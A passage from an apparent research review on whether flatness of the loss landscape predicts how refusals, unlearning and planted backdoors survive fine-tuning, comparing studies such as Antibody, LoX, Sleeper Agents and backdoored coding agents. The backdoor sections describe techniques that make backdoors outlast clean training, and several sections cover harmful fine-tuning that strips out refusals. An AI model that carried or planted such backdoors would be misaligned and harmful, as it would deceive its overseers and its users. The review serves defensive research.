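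### No separate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues did use random controls, but they tested a different procedure, on five Llama and Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they found the directions that account for most of the change made by alignment training. These directions span a candidate "safety subspace." They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that fell within the subspace.

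The subspace captured no more of the harmful updates than of the mathematics updates. In both cases, the part it captured raised mathematical accuracy or harmfulness more than the part captured by a random subspace of the same size. When the researchers removed the subspace from an update trained on both kinds of data, accuracy and harmfulness fell together. When they compared the updates directly, the harmful update also overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update.

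These overlaps are compatible with Yang and colleagues' near-zero cosines because the two measures can disagree completely. For example, in a layer with two inputs and two outputs, alignment training might change only the weight from input 1 to output 1, and harmful training only the weight from input 2 to output 1. The two updates would have a cosine of zero because they change different weights, but they would overlap fully by Ponkshe and colleagues' measure because both affect only output 1.

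The result is strong evidence against defenses that try to filter out harm by removing such a subspace. It is weaker evidence against the Alignment Instability Condition's assumption that refusals are sensitive to only a few directions. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for the directions in which training had moved the weights most, while the theory's sensitive directions and its Overlap Score come from the Fisher matrix. These two sets of directions could be different.

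### Distance without direction

Chen and colleagues report how far various changes move the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Set beside their plots, these distances show how much a basin's apparent size depends on the direction:

| Change to the weights | Distance moved | Refusals in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | about 251 | At least 90% safe on average |
| Official long-context version | 152 | Similar to random directions |
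| Return to the base model | 26 | Undoes the safety training |
| One epoch on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 | Narrower basin |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.07 | Rapid collapse |

They treat 251 as the basin's radius and conclude that common fine-tuning runs stay inside it. But the base model is also well inside that radius, and they excluded base models from their tests as "completely unable to engage in conversation." Being within 251 of the original weights evidently doesn't guarantee that any of these behaviors survive.

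The harmful update is about 3,500 times shorter than the noise. The plot for this update extends its direction far beyond the point where training stopped, so it doesn't show exactly where refusals failed. Even so, a radius measured with random noise mainly indicates how much random damage a model can tolerate, such as rounding errors from quantization. For fine-tuning, a short trial run on similar data would give a more relevant direction. The developer could then compare the basin's width in that direction with the distance the full run is likely to cover.

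## Experiments that flatten a safety behavior to make it last

The released models in those measurements got their flatness as a by-product of ordinary training. If flatness causes persistence, a developer should be able to make a safety behavior last longer by deliberately training it into a flat region. Several groups have tried this, but they don't all flatten the same loss:

- **The loss on safe answers** is low in a model that refuses harmful requests. If it is flat, the model should keep refusing when its weights move.
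- **The loss on harmful answers** is high in such a model. If it is flat, harmful training examples have little slope to follow.
- **The forget loss** is low once a model has lost some piece of knowledge. If it is flat, the knowledge should stay lost when the weights move.

Here, "flat" means low curvature when a loss is near its minimum. When the loss is high, "flat" mainly means a small slope, because a high loss is usually not near a minimum.

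### A plateau for harmful answers

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, consider a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers, some of it harmful. Before accepting any data, the company trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. It also has the same requests paired with compliant answers. If L_harm is the loss on those compliant answers, the method penalizes

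S(w) = L_harm(w) − min over ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(v)

The penalty is the largest drop in the harmful loss that a move of length ρ or less can produce. For small ρ, this is about ρ times the length of the gradient, so the penalty mainly removes slope.

S is also zero at a minimum of L_harm, where the model would comply with everything. The ordinary loss on refusals, L_align, keeps the model away from that minimum by keeping L_harm high. Each training step follows ∇L_align + λ∇S, with λ just large enough to make S fall by a set amount. If the refusal training already lowers S by that amount, λ is zero.

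A smaller slope slows harmful fine-tuning by an amount that depends on the optimizer. One step of gradient descent lowers the harmful loss by about η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, so cutting the gradient to a third makes the loss fall a ninth as fast. Adam rescales its steps, so on purely harmful data the loss would still fall about a third as fast. If most of the data is benign, the benign gradients set Adam's scale, and the loss again falls a ninth as fast. At most a quarter of the examples in Nguyen and colleagues' main tests were harmful, which is the more favorable setting for the defense.

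The standard test was to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest GSM8K mathematics problems, and then have a moderation model judge its answers to 699 malicious requests. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above.

| Defense | Harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
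| Weighting of fine-tuning examples | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Refusal training at shifted weights | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Flattening the harmful loss produced slightly less than half the total reduction. The weighting, which doesn't depend on flatness, compares the probability of each example's answer with that of a stock refusal and gives the example little weight if the refusal is more likely. This works only when the company controls the fine-tuning.

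Booster, an earlier method, uses the same update with a constant λ and resulted in 9.1% harmful answers on this test. The new flatness step alone did worse, at 13.0%, which is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' report that a varying λ consistently improves safety.

To check the mechanism, they measured each example's gradient just before fine-tuning. Harmful examples had smaller gradients than they did in the ordinary model, and smaller gradients than benign examples. This confirms that the model started on a plateau, but it doesn't show how wide the plateau was, and they didn't measure curvature.

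Booster's results with larger datasets suggest that its plateau was narrow. Harmful answers rose from 1.6% after fine-tuning on 500 examples to 9.1% with 1,000, 31.8% with 1,500 and 44.5% with 2,500. The ordinary model reached 23.9% with 1,000. Booster passed that level before 1,500, so it took less than 50% more fine-tuning data to produce the same rate of harmful answers.

The full Antibody defense lasted longer. The share of harmful answers stayed below 10% through 100 epochs in one test, but rose sharply when the learning rate reached 10⁻⁴, ten times the default. After fine-tuning on AlpacaEval instructions, 24.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 11.4% for a rival defense that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples.

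Antibody's safety training took 5.8 hours, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary baseline, and used compliant answers that were not in the baseline's training data. A control with the same data and computing time but no flatness penalty would show how much flatness contributes.

### Refusing at shifted weights

The last component in the table flattens the loss on safe answers. During safety training, Nguyen and colleagues shift a copy of the weights a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, which is the direction an attacker's first step would take. They then train the model to still refuse at the shifted weights. SAM would instead shift the weights in the direction that raises the loss on refusals fastest. The method therefore comes close to reducing the directional curvature that matters for harmful fine-tuning.

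They also added this component to Booster, without the weighting. Harmful answers fell from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and from 31.8% to 28.9% with 1,500, but rose from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. Preparing the refusals for a small shift in the harmful direction seems to help against moderate fine-tuning, but not against longer runs that move the weights much farther.

### Strengthening the safety update

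Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, changed the weights of a safety-trained model directly, with no further training. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's to get the safety update. They then used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size, and added the largest components a second time:

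W_new = W_base + ΔW + α · (the top k components of ΔW)

Here ΔW is the safety update. They chose the smallest k for which adding only the k largest components to the base model made it almost as safe as the safety-trained model. For their main Llama-2-7B model, k was only 6 and α was 1.25, so the six largest components became 2.25 times as strong.

The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning on five datasets. The last column is for a different defense, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

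| Fine-tuning data | No defense | LoX | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly instructions | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX helped on all five, and unlike mixing in safety examples, it doesn't require control over the fine-tuning. The obedience result is uncertain because it averages three LoX runs with results of 12%, 38% and 77%.

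To explain the improvement, Perin and colleagues plotted attack success over a plane in weight space. One axis was the direction in which LoX moved the weights, and the other was the average fine-tuning update, so the plot includes the direction of actual fine-tuning, unlike a plot along random directions. The original model was in a narrow valley of safe behavior, close to the boundary with unsafe behavior, while the LoX model was in a wide, flat area.

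But the plot shows each attack only as a success or a failure, so like the earlier maps of safety basins, it can't distinguish flatness from a stronger initial tendency to refuse. LoX amplifies the changes that taught the model to refuse, so it could move the model away from the boundary without reducing the curvature. Plotting the probability of refusal over the same plane would help tell the two explanations apart.

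More safety training had a similar effect to LoX. When Perin and colleagues increased the number of safety examples from 22,500 to 65,600 without applying LoX, attack success after GSM8K fine-tuning fell from 47% to 11%. Applying LoX to the model trained on 22,500 examples reduced it to 13%.

Distance alone is a less likely explanation. Adding the entire safety update a second time left attack success on the obedience test at about 85%, the same as with no defense. Adding only the top 100 components reduced it to 7%, although that moves the weights a shorter distance. The strength of the change also matters in a way that a simple account of distance or flatness doesn't predict. Adding the top six components at half strength raised attack success to 98%, which is worse than with no defense.

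Stronger fine-tuning removed the benefit in one case. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ on GSM8K, the LoX model was no safer than the original after one or six epochs, and less safe after two. LoX also made the Llama model with less safety training more vulnerable to the obedience examples, raising attack success from 69% to 81%. Even before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered average helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5.

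### Keeping removed knowledge from returning

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. They train the model to get worse at predicting a forget set, such as texts about biological weapons, and train it on a retain set to preserve its other abilities. The removed knowledge can return when someone briefly fine-tunes the model on a few related texts, which is called relearning.

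Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat this as a contest over the forget loss. Unlearning lowers that loss, and the attacker tries to raise it again by changing the weights by some δ. If the attacker can move them a distance of at most ρ, the developer should

minimize over w: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(w + δ) ] + μ L_retain(w)

where μ sets the importance of the retained abilities. This is SAM applied only to the forget loss. As in ordinary SAM, the attacker's best move for small ρ is straight uphill, which raises the forget loss by about ρ‖g‖, where g is its gradient. The defense therefore penalizes ‖g‖. The derivative of ‖g‖ is Hv, where H is the Hessian of the forget loss and v = g/‖g‖, so each training step depends on curvature along the gradient.

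Fan and colleagues conclude that training drives Hv toward zero. The derivation doesn't establish this, because training can stop when the terms of the total gradient cancel, even if Hv is large.

The derivation also assumes a very limited attacker, who can move the weights a distance of at most ρ. The experiments set ρ to 0.01, but at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam's first step moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 0.08. Whether the defense works against ordinary relearning therefore has to be tested by experiment.

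They tested it on Zephyr-7B-beta using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The baseline was negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the forget texts as examples of what not to produce. They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss:

- **Random smoothing** averages the loss over copies of the model with random noise in the weights.
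- **Curvature regularization** penalizes how much the gradient changes a short distance uphill.
- **Gradient penalty** adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss explicitly.
- **Weight averaging** averages the weights from several points in training.

The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, so lower is better. Guessing would give 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, 3 epochs |
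|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| Random smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| Curvature regularization | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| Gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| Weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

All five smoothing methods slowed relearning, and SAM slowed it most. But even with SAM, relearning from 60 texts restored much of the knowledge. With NPO alone, it returned the model almost to its original level.

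Fan and colleagues checked flatness by plotting the loss on the forget texts along two random directions. All five methods gave a smoother surface than NPO alone. Yet after three epochs of relearning on 20 texts, accuracy ranged from 41% to 58%, so smoothness along random directions isn't enough to identify a durable method. Random smoothing targets average-case sharpness, and its protection was almost gone after three epochs. Measuring curvature along the actual relearning update would better test the proposed mechanism.

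SAM may simply have removed more knowledge, even though the starting scores were equal. Once accuracy is close to guessing, the test can't measure how much deeper the unlearning goes. Fan and colleagues' experiment with adversarial prompts gives some reason to suspect that SAM did remove more. The prompts leave the weights unchanged, yet they recovered knowledge from the NPO model and not from the SAM model. Under these prompts, the NPO model's probabilities for the first few words of an answer were still close to the original model's, while the SAM model's had moved much farther away.

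The benefit also varied with the unlearning method and the data. With RMU, which edits only three of the model's 32 layers, SAM reduced accuracy after relearning 20 texts from 61% to just 58%. On MUSE, which tests whether a model retains content from particular books or news articles, relearning brought the score for verbatim recall of news to 56.6 with NPO and 51.5 with SAM. The original model scored 58.3, so most of the memorized text returned either way.

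Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, applied the same idea to hallucinations, in which a model describes objects that aren't in a picture. After standard unlearning, the hallucination rate of the vision-language model LLaVA rose from 41.8% to 48.9% when it relearned 140 examples. With SAM, the rate rose only from 34.4% to 34.6%. The difference is large, but SAM had also removed more hallucinations before relearning. For another model, mPLUG-Owl, the rate rose by 15.5 points without SAM and by 8.5 points with it, so SAM reduced relearning there but didn't stop it.

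### When the knowledge was flat to begin with

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) separated the effect of using SAM during original training from the effect of using it during unlearning. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and then made them unlearn roughly 5% of the training images. To test relearning, they trained each network on all the forgotten images for one more epoch and measured how many percentage points of accuracy it regained.

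They used adaptive SAM, which scales each weight change to the size of the weight, and three unlearning methods. NegGrad raises the loss on the images to be forgotten while lowering it on the rest. Random labeling trains the network to give those images random labels. Sharp MinMax divides the weights into two parts. It uses SAM on one to preserve what was learned from the retained images and increases sharpness in the other to remove what was learned from the rest.

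The table gives the accuracy regained at the lowest relearning rate, averaged over three sets of images.

| Unlearning method | Original training without SAM: unlearning without / with SAM | Original training with SAM: unlearning without / with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 8.6 / 8.5 | 10.3 / 9.3 |
| Random labeling | 7.1 / 6.2 | 8.6 / 7.4 |
| Sharp MinMax | 13.1 / 8.3 | 15.1 / 8.8 |

Using SAM during unlearning reduced relearning by about 0.1 to 4.8 points in networks originally trained without it. But at the highest relearning rate, networks unlearned with NegGrad regained slightly more with SAM (13.0 points) than without it (12.8).

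Sharp MinMax gave the largest benefit, even though it sharpens the loss on the forgotten images. With SAM, its networks relearned about as much as NegGrad's. So a flat loss on the forgotten images isn't necessary to resist relearning, at least in these classifiers. Tang and Khanna attribute the resistance to keeping the weights for retained and forgotten images separate, which limits the damage from relearning to the sharp part.

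The networks originally trained with SAM relearned more in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by about 1.2 points on average. SAM may have protected everything the network learned, including the images it later had to forget. This would fit Watts and colleagues' finding that language models pretrained with SAM forget less. If so, flattening helps a safety measure when it is done during unlearning, but works against it when done while the model is learning the unwanted knowledge.

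But the differences are small, and Tang and Khanna report only how much accuracy each network regained, so a larger gain may only mean that the network had forgotten more. Watts and colleagues' two OLMo-2-1B models would allow a better test in language models. A researcher could remove the same knowledge from both until their losses on the forget texts matched, then fine-tune both on a few of those texts and compare how quickly the knowledge returned.

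## Backdoor experiments: what outlasts fine-tuning

Persistence is easier to study in backdoors than in refusals. The researcher plants the backdoor behavior, switches it on by adding the trigger to an input, and counts how often it appears before and after fine-tuning. Refusals come from several rounds of training, and someone has to judge whether each answer counts as one. A model without the backdoor provides a baseline. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), clean models never showed the planted behavior, even when the trigger was present. Ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, so any damage to the backdoor is a side effect, as damage to refusals usually is.

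The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Some of their models inserted security flaws into code when a trigger appeared. These backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to Zhan, Lyu and colleagues in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such behaviors can also survive supervised fine-tuning and training on inputs designed to provoke them, and that training on those inputs may only teach a model to recognize its trigger better.

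In the same 2026 study, however, ordinary fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others and left others intact. If flatness causes persistence, the backdoors that survive should be those in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

### Flatter backdoors in image classifiers

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, tested whether a flatter loss landscape helps backdoors in image classifiers survive fine-tuning. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ten classes of ImageNet. To flatten the landscape, they used SAM on a mix of clean and triggered images. They combined SAM with techniques from continual learning, which tries to preserve old skills while a network learns new ones. Then they fine-tuned the networks on clean images.

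On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, these backdoors usually still worked on more than 95% of triggered images, while ordinary backdoors often worked on fewer than 5%. On the ImageNet classes, attack success after fine-tuning was 36% to 100% with the combined method and 1% to 13% without it.

The table shows how each of the two ingredients separately affects attack success after four kinds of fine-tuning, for one type of backdoor on CIFAR-10. In distillation, one fine-tuned copy of the network guides the training of another.

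| How the network learned the backdoor | Gentle fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning | Distillation | Fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| SAM only | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Continual learning only | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone hardly protected the backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning or distillation. Continual learning provided most of the protection, although adding SAM to it raised survival under stronger fine-tuning from 40.5% to 100%. Against fine-tuning that itself used SAM, continual learning alone barely helped, but SAM alone was enough to preserve the backdoor.

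A flat backdoor loss doesn't easily explain this pattern. The gentle fine-tuning and the fine-tuning with SAM used the same learning rate and number of epochs, so a flat backdoor loss should have limited the damage from both. But the backdoor trained with SAM alone survived fine-tuning with SAM and mostly disappeared under gentle fine-tuning. More likely, a network trained with SAM is already in a flat region of the clean loss, so more SAM training would move it little. Clean accuracy fits this explanation, since it fell from 90.2% to 87.6% under gentle fine-tuning but stayed at 90.5% under fine-tuning with SAM.

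Pham and colleagues explain their results with the second-order formula. They assume that SAM brings the top eigenvalue close to zero, but they measured the slope of the clean loss during fine-tuning instead. The slope was much smaller early on for networks trained with the combined method, so those networks probably moved less.

On ImageNet, fine-tuning with SAM cut the clean accuracy of one ordinary backdoored network from 89.7% to 37.1%, while the accuracy of a network trained with the combined method fell only from 89.2% to 83.6%. This also suggests that fine-tuning changed the second network less overall, so the survival of its backdoor isn't necessarily due to low curvature.

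Pham and colleagues also flattened the loss on a mixture of clean and triggered images, with only about a tenth containing the trigger. Even if the clean loss has no negative curvature, the backdoor loss can be up to ten times as curved as the combined loss in any given direction.

### Flatness as a way to remove backdoors

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used SAM for the opposite purpose. They fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on clean images amounting to 5% of the original training data. These are the averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet:

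| | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.7% | 91.2% | 89.6% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.8% | 91.8% | 41.8% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 2.5% | 92.1% | 1.2% | 52.2% |

Attacks differ widely around the average for ordinary fine-tuning. Two backdoors on CIFAR-10 both started at about 99% success, but fine-tuning reduced one to 1% and the other only to 94%. Initial attack success is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

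Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning often fails because the network already fits the clean images. The gradient is then tiny, so the weights hardly change. SAM can still move the weights if the clean loss is sharp.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how flatness can both protect and remove a backdoor. Its clean loss is ½(1 + y²)x², and its backdoor loss is ½h(y − 2)², where h is the backdoor's curvature. Every point with x = 0 fits the clean data perfectly, so these points form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is 1 + y², which is 5 at y = 2 and 1 at y = 0.

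Suppose the network starts at (0, 2), where the backdoor works perfectly. The clean loss has no slope there, so ordinary fine-tuning on clean data leaves the backdoor in place. SAM computes the slope a short distance ρ up the side of the valley, where the clean loss also slopes along y, by 2ρ², because the valley is narrower at y = 2 than at y = 0. SAM therefore moves the weights along the valley toward y = 0, and the backdoor loss rises from 0 to 2h, which is 2 when h = 1 and 0.02 when h = 0.01.

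The two uses of SAM are therefore consistent. Flattening the backdoor's loss makes h smaller, which protects the backdoor. Flattening only the clean loss moves the weights to where clean performance is least sensitive, and the backdoor may not work there. SAM would not move a network that learned its backdoor at y = 0. This may be how the SAM-only network in Pham and colleagues' experiment kept its backdoor.

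Zhu and colleagues instead credit weight shrinkage. In their networks, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor tended to have large weights, and their adaptive version of SAM shrank those weights most. They didn't measure curvature. In the two-weight example, moving toward y = 0 shrinks a weight and also flattens the clean loss, so both explanations could be right.

Backdoor removal can also be less thorough than it appears. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that cleaned and backdoored networks sat in separate basins, but most cleaned networks regained more than 20% attack success before the halfway point on a path toward the backdoored network.

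### Curvature of the clean loss and the backdoor loss

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, did measure curvature, tracking it through training for four attacks on CIFAR-10. By the end, the backdoored networks had much larger top eigenvalues than a clean one. They then removed backdoors by penalizing the trace of the Fisher information matrix while protecting the weights that mattered most for clean images. Across 14 attacks, this lowered attack success by 95.9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.3. SAM lowered attack success by nearly as much, 94.3 points, but reduced clean accuracy by 4.5.

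Karim and colleagues attribute the sharpness of backdoored networks to the need to learn both clean and poisoned data. Their theorem is weaker evidence of this sharpness than the measurements are, because it shows that a backdoored network has a higher upper bound on its curvature, which doesn't imply that the curvature itself is higher.

These measurements describe the network's sensitivity on correctly labeled images. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) likewise measured curvature on clean data and found that successful removal was associated with flatter minima. To predict whether a backdoor will survive, we would need the curvature of the backdoor's own loss, computed on triggered inputs with the attacker's chosen outputs as labels.

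*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studied backdoors in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and an attacker controls a few of them. It compared an ordinary backdoor with one designed to last longer. For each, it measured the curvature of the loss right after the attack and counted how many rounds of clean training the backdoor lasted once the attacker stopped participating.

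| | Image classifier, ordinary backdoor | Image classifier, longer-lived backdoor | Text classifier, ordinary backdoor | Text classifier, longer-lived backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds survived | 116 | 405 | 278 | 416 |
| Top eigenvalue | 899 | 210 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Trace | 2,331 | 668 | 0.097 | 0.027 |

In both models, the backdoor that lasted longer had the flatter loss. This is some of the most direct evidence for the flatness hypothesis, because the researchers measured the flatness of the backdoor's own loss before clean training began. But the longer-lived backdoor was also designed to conflict less with other users' updates, which could explain its survival even if flatness had no effect.

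Absolute curvature is a poor guide to how long backdoors last in different models. The longer-lived backdoor in the image classifier outlasted the ordinary backdoor in the text classifier, even though its top eigenvalue was about 50,000 times as large. The tasks, architectures and sizes of the later updates all differed, so a curvature threshold from one model can't be applied to another.

The text classifier was an LSTM, an older and smaller kind of network than today's language models. Zhang and colleagues also put backdoors into GPT-2, a transformer, and found them much harder to erase, but they reported curvature only for the two classifiers.

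Few studies have measured curvature directly in backdoored transformers. In one of them, *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the attention weights of text classifiers until each model gave a chosen wrong label to a few ordinary sentences. At the shifted weights, ten backdoored models had smaller Hessian eigenvalues than ten clean ones. Karim and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured a different loss at a different point. Zeng and colleagues used such differences to look for hidden backdoors, much as Scherlis and Belrose hope to use local volume, and did not test whether flatter backdoors survive fine-tuning.

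### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied language models that work as coding agents, reading files and running commands to fix software problems. They planted a backdoor that made the agent issue a harmful command, then trained the agent in two stages that a developer might use. They first used supervised fine-tuning on clean examples of successful work, then reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task.

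| Model | Before | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is one case and the changes during reinforcement learning are negligible. In a second test, which placed the trigger earlier in the agent's work, success for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, which could be chance with so few cases. The harmful command never appeared on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

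Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor intact because it changed the weights less. It ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is inherently less likely than supervised fine-tuning to remove existing behaviors.

Results from other language model experiments vary widely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and below 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that one of its two backdoor designs survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. But it counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked. By that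 standard, a backdoor that works 2% of the time would score about 48%, so these results aren't directly comparable with Zhan and colleagues'.

### Strength and gradient agreement

To explain which backdoors survive clean fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues start with one small training step. Write L_b for the backdoor loss, g_b for its gradient, g_c for the gradient of the clean loss and η for the learning rate. After one step on clean data,

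new L_b ≈ L_b − η g_bᵀg_c

The formula suggests two factors:

- Strength is −log L_b, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. It is higher when the model is more certain to produce the planted behavior.
- Gradient agreement is g_bᵀg_c / ‖g_b‖, the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor's gradient. If it's positive, clean training initially strengthens the backdoor. If it's negative, clean training weakens it.

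Zhan and colleagues made versions of a backdoored model that differed mainly in either strength or agreement. When they varied strength and kept agreement close to zero, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest versions to 95% for the strongest. When they varied agreement at two fixed levels of strength, the backdoor's survival generally rose with agreement, though not at every step. They caution that the versions separate the two factors only approximately.

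The three original models fit this account. The 7B model's backdoor was the strongest and survived best, and its agreement was the least negative (−0.079, compared with −0.121 for the 3B and −0.135 for the 30B). Attackers can also make a backdoor last longer, and in the 7B model this raised the backdoor's success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

### Does flatness add anything?

Zhan and colleagues' analysis includes only the first-order term. Directional curvature would supply the second-order term, so in principle it adds information. But the usual measures of flatness may add little to what strength already shows, because high confidence alone can make a model look flat.

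Suppose there are two backdoors, A and B, each described by the log odds that the model produces the planted behavior. For a confident model, these log odds roughly equal the backdoor's strength as Zhan and colleagues measure it, which was between 9.5 and 10.9 in the three original models. Suppose also that fine-tuning moves the weights 12 units in a direction that lowers both backdoors' log odds by 1 per unit.

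| | Backdoor A | Backdoor B |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds before fine-tuning | 11 | 14 |
| Loss before fine-tuning | 0.000017 | 0.0000008 |
| Directional curvature before fine-tuning | 0.000017 | 0.0000008 |
| Log odds after fine-tuning | −1 | 2 |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 27% | 88% |

B is twenty times as flat as A and survives much better. But the same weight change affects their log odds equally, so B's only advantage is that its log odds start higher. A plot of survival against curvature would show a strong correlation, which would disappear after controlling for strength. The comparison in *Neurotoxin* didn't control for strength in this way.

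The second-order formula also fails here. It predicts that A's loss after fine-tuning will be about 0.0014, but the true loss is 1.31, over 900 times as high. The formula fails because the loss curve is almost flat where the model is confident and steepens only as its confidence falls. Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually overestimated forgetting of web text, but language models are rarely this certain about ordinary text. Local curvature could make a planted behavior, or a refusal that the model gives almost every time, look much more durable than it is.

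Measuring how the log odds change along the fine-tuning direction would avoid this problem. Gradient agreement already partly avoids it, because dividing by ‖g_b‖ removes the effect of confidence on the size of the backdoor's gradient. But agreement describes only the start of fine-tuning. After a short time t, the backdoor's gradient has changed by about −tH_b g_c, where H_b is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. Curvature could therefore cause two backdoors with equal strength and equal initial agreement to weaken at different rates, much as the Alignment Instability Condition predicts for refusals.

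Zhan and colleagues' model versions would be a good place to look for this effect. Survival didn't rise steadily with agreement even among versions of similar strength, so something else, or chance, must explain the remaining variation. A researcher could measure how quickly each version's log odds fall during a short trial run of clean fine-tuning, and check whether they fell more slowly in the versions that survived better than expected.

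## Tests of forecasts: which behaviors will survive?

Most of the studies so far measured damage after the later training had happened. A forecast has to be made before the full training run, using only what a developer knows by then, perhaps including results from a trial run that uses much less compute. It has to rank several behaviors, models or datasets, since one correct prediction could be luck. It also has to beat simple alternatives, such as reading the dataset or repeating a refusal test after the trial run.

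Directional curvature can show which of seven datasets will most damage a model's refusals, because each dataset moves the weights in its own direction. Average-case sharpness and basin size each have a single value before fine-tuning, whatever data comes next, so they can't be used to rank the datasets.

### The Overlap Score

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proposed both the Alignment Instability Condition and the Overlap Score. (This is a different Springer from the one who led the overtraining study.) For each weight matrix, they take d, the change that fine-tuning made to its entries, and compute

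Overlap Score = (Rd)ᵀ F (Rd)

R is a random matrix that compresses the millions of entries in d to 4,096 numbers. F is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers, compressed in the same way. Without compression, the score would be dᵀFd, which is twice the damage that the second-order formula predicts. The score therefore depends on both the length of the update and the curvature along it.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

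| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
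| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

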